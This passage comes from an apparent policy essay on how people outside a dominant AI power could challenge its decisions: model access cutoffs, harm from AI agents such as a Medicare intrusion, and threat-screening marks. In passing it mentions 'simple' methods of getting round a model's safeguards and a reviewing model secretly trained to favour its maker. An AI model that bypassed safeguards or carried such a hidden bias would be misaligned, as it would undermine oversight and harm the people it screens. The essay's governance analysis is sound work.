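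Sytsma's simulations suggest that followers gain much more by acting while they are only slightly behind. They can often delay or prevent dominance that comes from investment and wide use, but can do little once AI is rapidly improving itself. Other countries should therefore ask for a complaints channel while the leader still needs something from them. In late June 2026 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable". Governments that provide part of that chain could have asked, in return, for a right to challenge orders like the one in June.

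### What a reviewer would need to see

The hospital case would need the least technical evidence. A reviewer would want the order, the rules in force, the reasons for the decision and any advice about less harmful options. The government might refuse to give the reasons. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June it had not received specific details of the security concern. A foreign hospital would be unlikely to learn more.

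In the agent case, the reviewer would need a log of every command the agent ran, its instructions, and the name of the person or company that sent it. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own records, which suggests that good logs can settle whether an agent caused a particular loss. But the company holding the logs would also have to pay. It could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body so that any later change would show, though this would not reveal actions the company never logged.

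Reviewing a threat mark would require the most access. The reviewer would need the data about the traveller, the score that triggers a mark, the exact version of the model, and tests showing how often it makes mistakes about people like him. The reviewer could then rerun the decision with one detail changed, which the Ombudsperson cannot do with an intelligence report. If the mark disappears when the reviewer removes a surname that the traveller shares with a wanted man, it probably rests on a confusion of names. The AI power would have to keep old versions of its model and let an outsider use them. Asking the model to explain itself would be a poor substitute, since its explanation may not match what produced the score.

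The auditors companies hire under the White House accord will examine some of this material. But the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a complaints body could not assume that the auditors' reports were comparable. A simpler safeguard is to count missing evidence against whoever withholds it, as Ombudsperson Richard Malanjum did when governments sent him nothing. This would not stop a power from handing over only the files that helped its case.

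### A thousand wrongly marked people

Suppose the system screens one million people and wrongly marks 1,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent. The Ombudsperson's office has accepted about eight petitions a year, so at that rate it would take 125 years to hear all 1,000 cases.

The office has three people, so hearing every case within a year would take 125 offices of its size, or 375 staff, which a rich government could easily afford. If the system screened one billion people, however, it would wrongly mark one million, and hearing their cases within a year would take 375,000 staff.

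Reviewers would also have to separate the mistaken marks from the correct ones. If 100 of the first million people were real threats and the system caught them all, 1,100 people would be marked and 91 per cent of them would be harmless. A system that sounds accurate can therefore be wrong about most of the people it marks, so reviewers should not treat a mark as strong evidence.

Many of the 1,000 mistakes would probably share a few causes, such as confused names or badly translated messages. A reviewer with the power to investigate patterns could find one cause and clear everyone it affected, including people who never complained. The Ombudsperson hears petitions one at a time and cannot do this.

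AI could also help with individual cases by translating documents, comparing identities and drafting reports. But if the dominant power supplied the reviewing system, that system might repeat the original system's mistakes, or its maker might have secretly trained it to favour the power. Reviewers could reduce these risks by choosing among several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for governments' critical systems, and by running the software on their own computers. Outsiders by definition cannot match a dominant power's AI, so they might have to use a weaker model. It may be good enough to spot a mix-up between names but not to follow a complicated chain of evidence.

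Reviewers could measure the system's reliability by testing it on cases whose answers they already knew and by having people check a random sample of its work. They could also let software clear people but require a human to approve any decision to keep a mark against someone. The power would worry that a real terrorist might learn to fool the software, so it would probably insist that humans check some of the clearances too.

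### Speed and irreversible harm

The June order lasted 18 days. World Bank staff get longer than that just to reply to an Inspection Panel complaint, and recent petitions to the Ombudsperson have taken more than a year. Patients whose hospital had lost the software that reads its scans could not wait that long.

A reviewer would therefore need the power to suspend a decision while considering it. For essential services, the rules could also require several months' notice, or let hospitals keep using an older version of the model. If the dominant power believed that continued use was dangerous, it could cut off access at once, but the cut would lapse after a week or two unless the reviewer agreed to extend it. Governments will argue that some threats leave no time for this. The June case gives them some support, because a way around a model's safeguards could in principle let criminals attack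 hospitals too. However, Anthropic called the methods "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses, and a quick independent review could have tested that claim.

An AI agent can do damage in minutes, faster than any complaints procedure can act. If a water plant failed, the claims commission could pay for repairs but could not bring back anyone who died. Harm like this calls for a check beforehand. The Forethought plan would spread data centres across the founding members and give the leaders of each a switch to shut them down. The switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, but they could also stop a dangerous system. Countries outside the project would not have a switch.

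### Why a dominant power might accept a check

Intelsat is the best historical example of a leading state accepting limits on a technology it dominated. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built a satellite network alone and faced little foreign pressure to share it. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. It began with about 60 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed some allied support. It also promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, which took effect in 1973 and capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent.

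A leading AI power may have similar needs. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says 80 per cent of its consumer use is outside the United States, and many of its staff are foreign. The article also warns that cutting foreigners off would give them a reason to side with China. A complaints channel might make foreign hospitals and governments more willing to depend on American models.

The leading country may also be divided. Its companies compete to sell abroad, its legislators may distrust its president, and many of its citizens care about how it treats foreigners. Legislators might support a body that reviews the president, and a president might support one that reviews AI companies as a way to control those companies. In Susan Park's account, controlling the development banks was one American motive for their complaints offices.

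### Why it might refuse

The United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up less than it might seem by promising to share control of Intelsat later. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought concedes that a country whose dominance was growing might be less willing to make such a promise, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member that had gained a decisive advantage. Intelsat mainly served commercial customers, and armed forces kept separate systems for their secrets. AI has far more important military uses, and a government can call almost any complaint about it a security matter.

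American nuclear policy is a less encouraging precedent. The United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War and resumed cooperation in the 1950s, once Britain had developed weapons technology of its own. The Straits Times compares this with AI. If the comparison holds, countries that cannot build advanced models will get less consideration than those that can.

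A dominant power could also abandon its promises. An American president, for example, could withdraw the executive order behind the Data Protection Review Court. A treaty would be harder to abandon openly, but a government that needed nothing from the other signatories would lose little by breaking it.

A dominant power has more reason to refuse outside review of some decisions than of others. Correcting the record of someone wrongly marked as a threat takes little effort and makes the screening system more accurate, so even a power that cared nothing for foreigners would have a reason to allow it. The power can afford to compensate people for accidents if it can cap the total in advance. But letting an outsider decide whether it may cut off a rival country would mean giving up one of the main benefits of dominance. A power that accepted the first two kinds of review could cite them as proof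 of its fairness while refusing the third.

### Design features

Some features have support from the earlier channels, but nobody has tried any of them against a dominant AI power.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Untested part |
|---|---|---|
| The complainant wins unless the power acts by a deadline | Delisting through the UN Ombudsperson | Whether it works when one government can override the advice |
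| Money set aside before any damage | Haiti, where the UN asked for donations afterwards and got about 5 per cent | A fund for damage by AI agents |
| A treaty signed while others can still withhold supplies or money | Intelsat, and the US Congress's pressure on the World Bank | Whether the power would honour it once dominant |
| Missing evidence counts against whoever withholds it | The Ombudsperson's practice | Access to models and logs |
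| Notice and temporary suspension for essential services | The June order, which ended faster than existing offices could have acted | Whether a power would accept any delay on security grounds |
| Reviewing software that the power does not control | None from the seven channels | All of it |

The first three matter most, because complaints bodies have usually had little effect when the institution could safely do nothing. A fixed, non-renewable term for the reviewer would also be sensible. The channel should be open to people of any nationality and let campaign groups file on their behalf, since complaints made with such help have done better at the development banks.

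Governments could test several of these features now. A government that already uses AI to screen visa applicants could let some refused applicants appeal to an independent reviewer with access to the model, then compare the results with those of its ordinary appeals. It could also plant known errors to see how many the reviewer caught. This trial would show whether outsiders can review AI decisions quickly and accurately, and what it costs, while the government running it still has to answer to rivals and trading partners.
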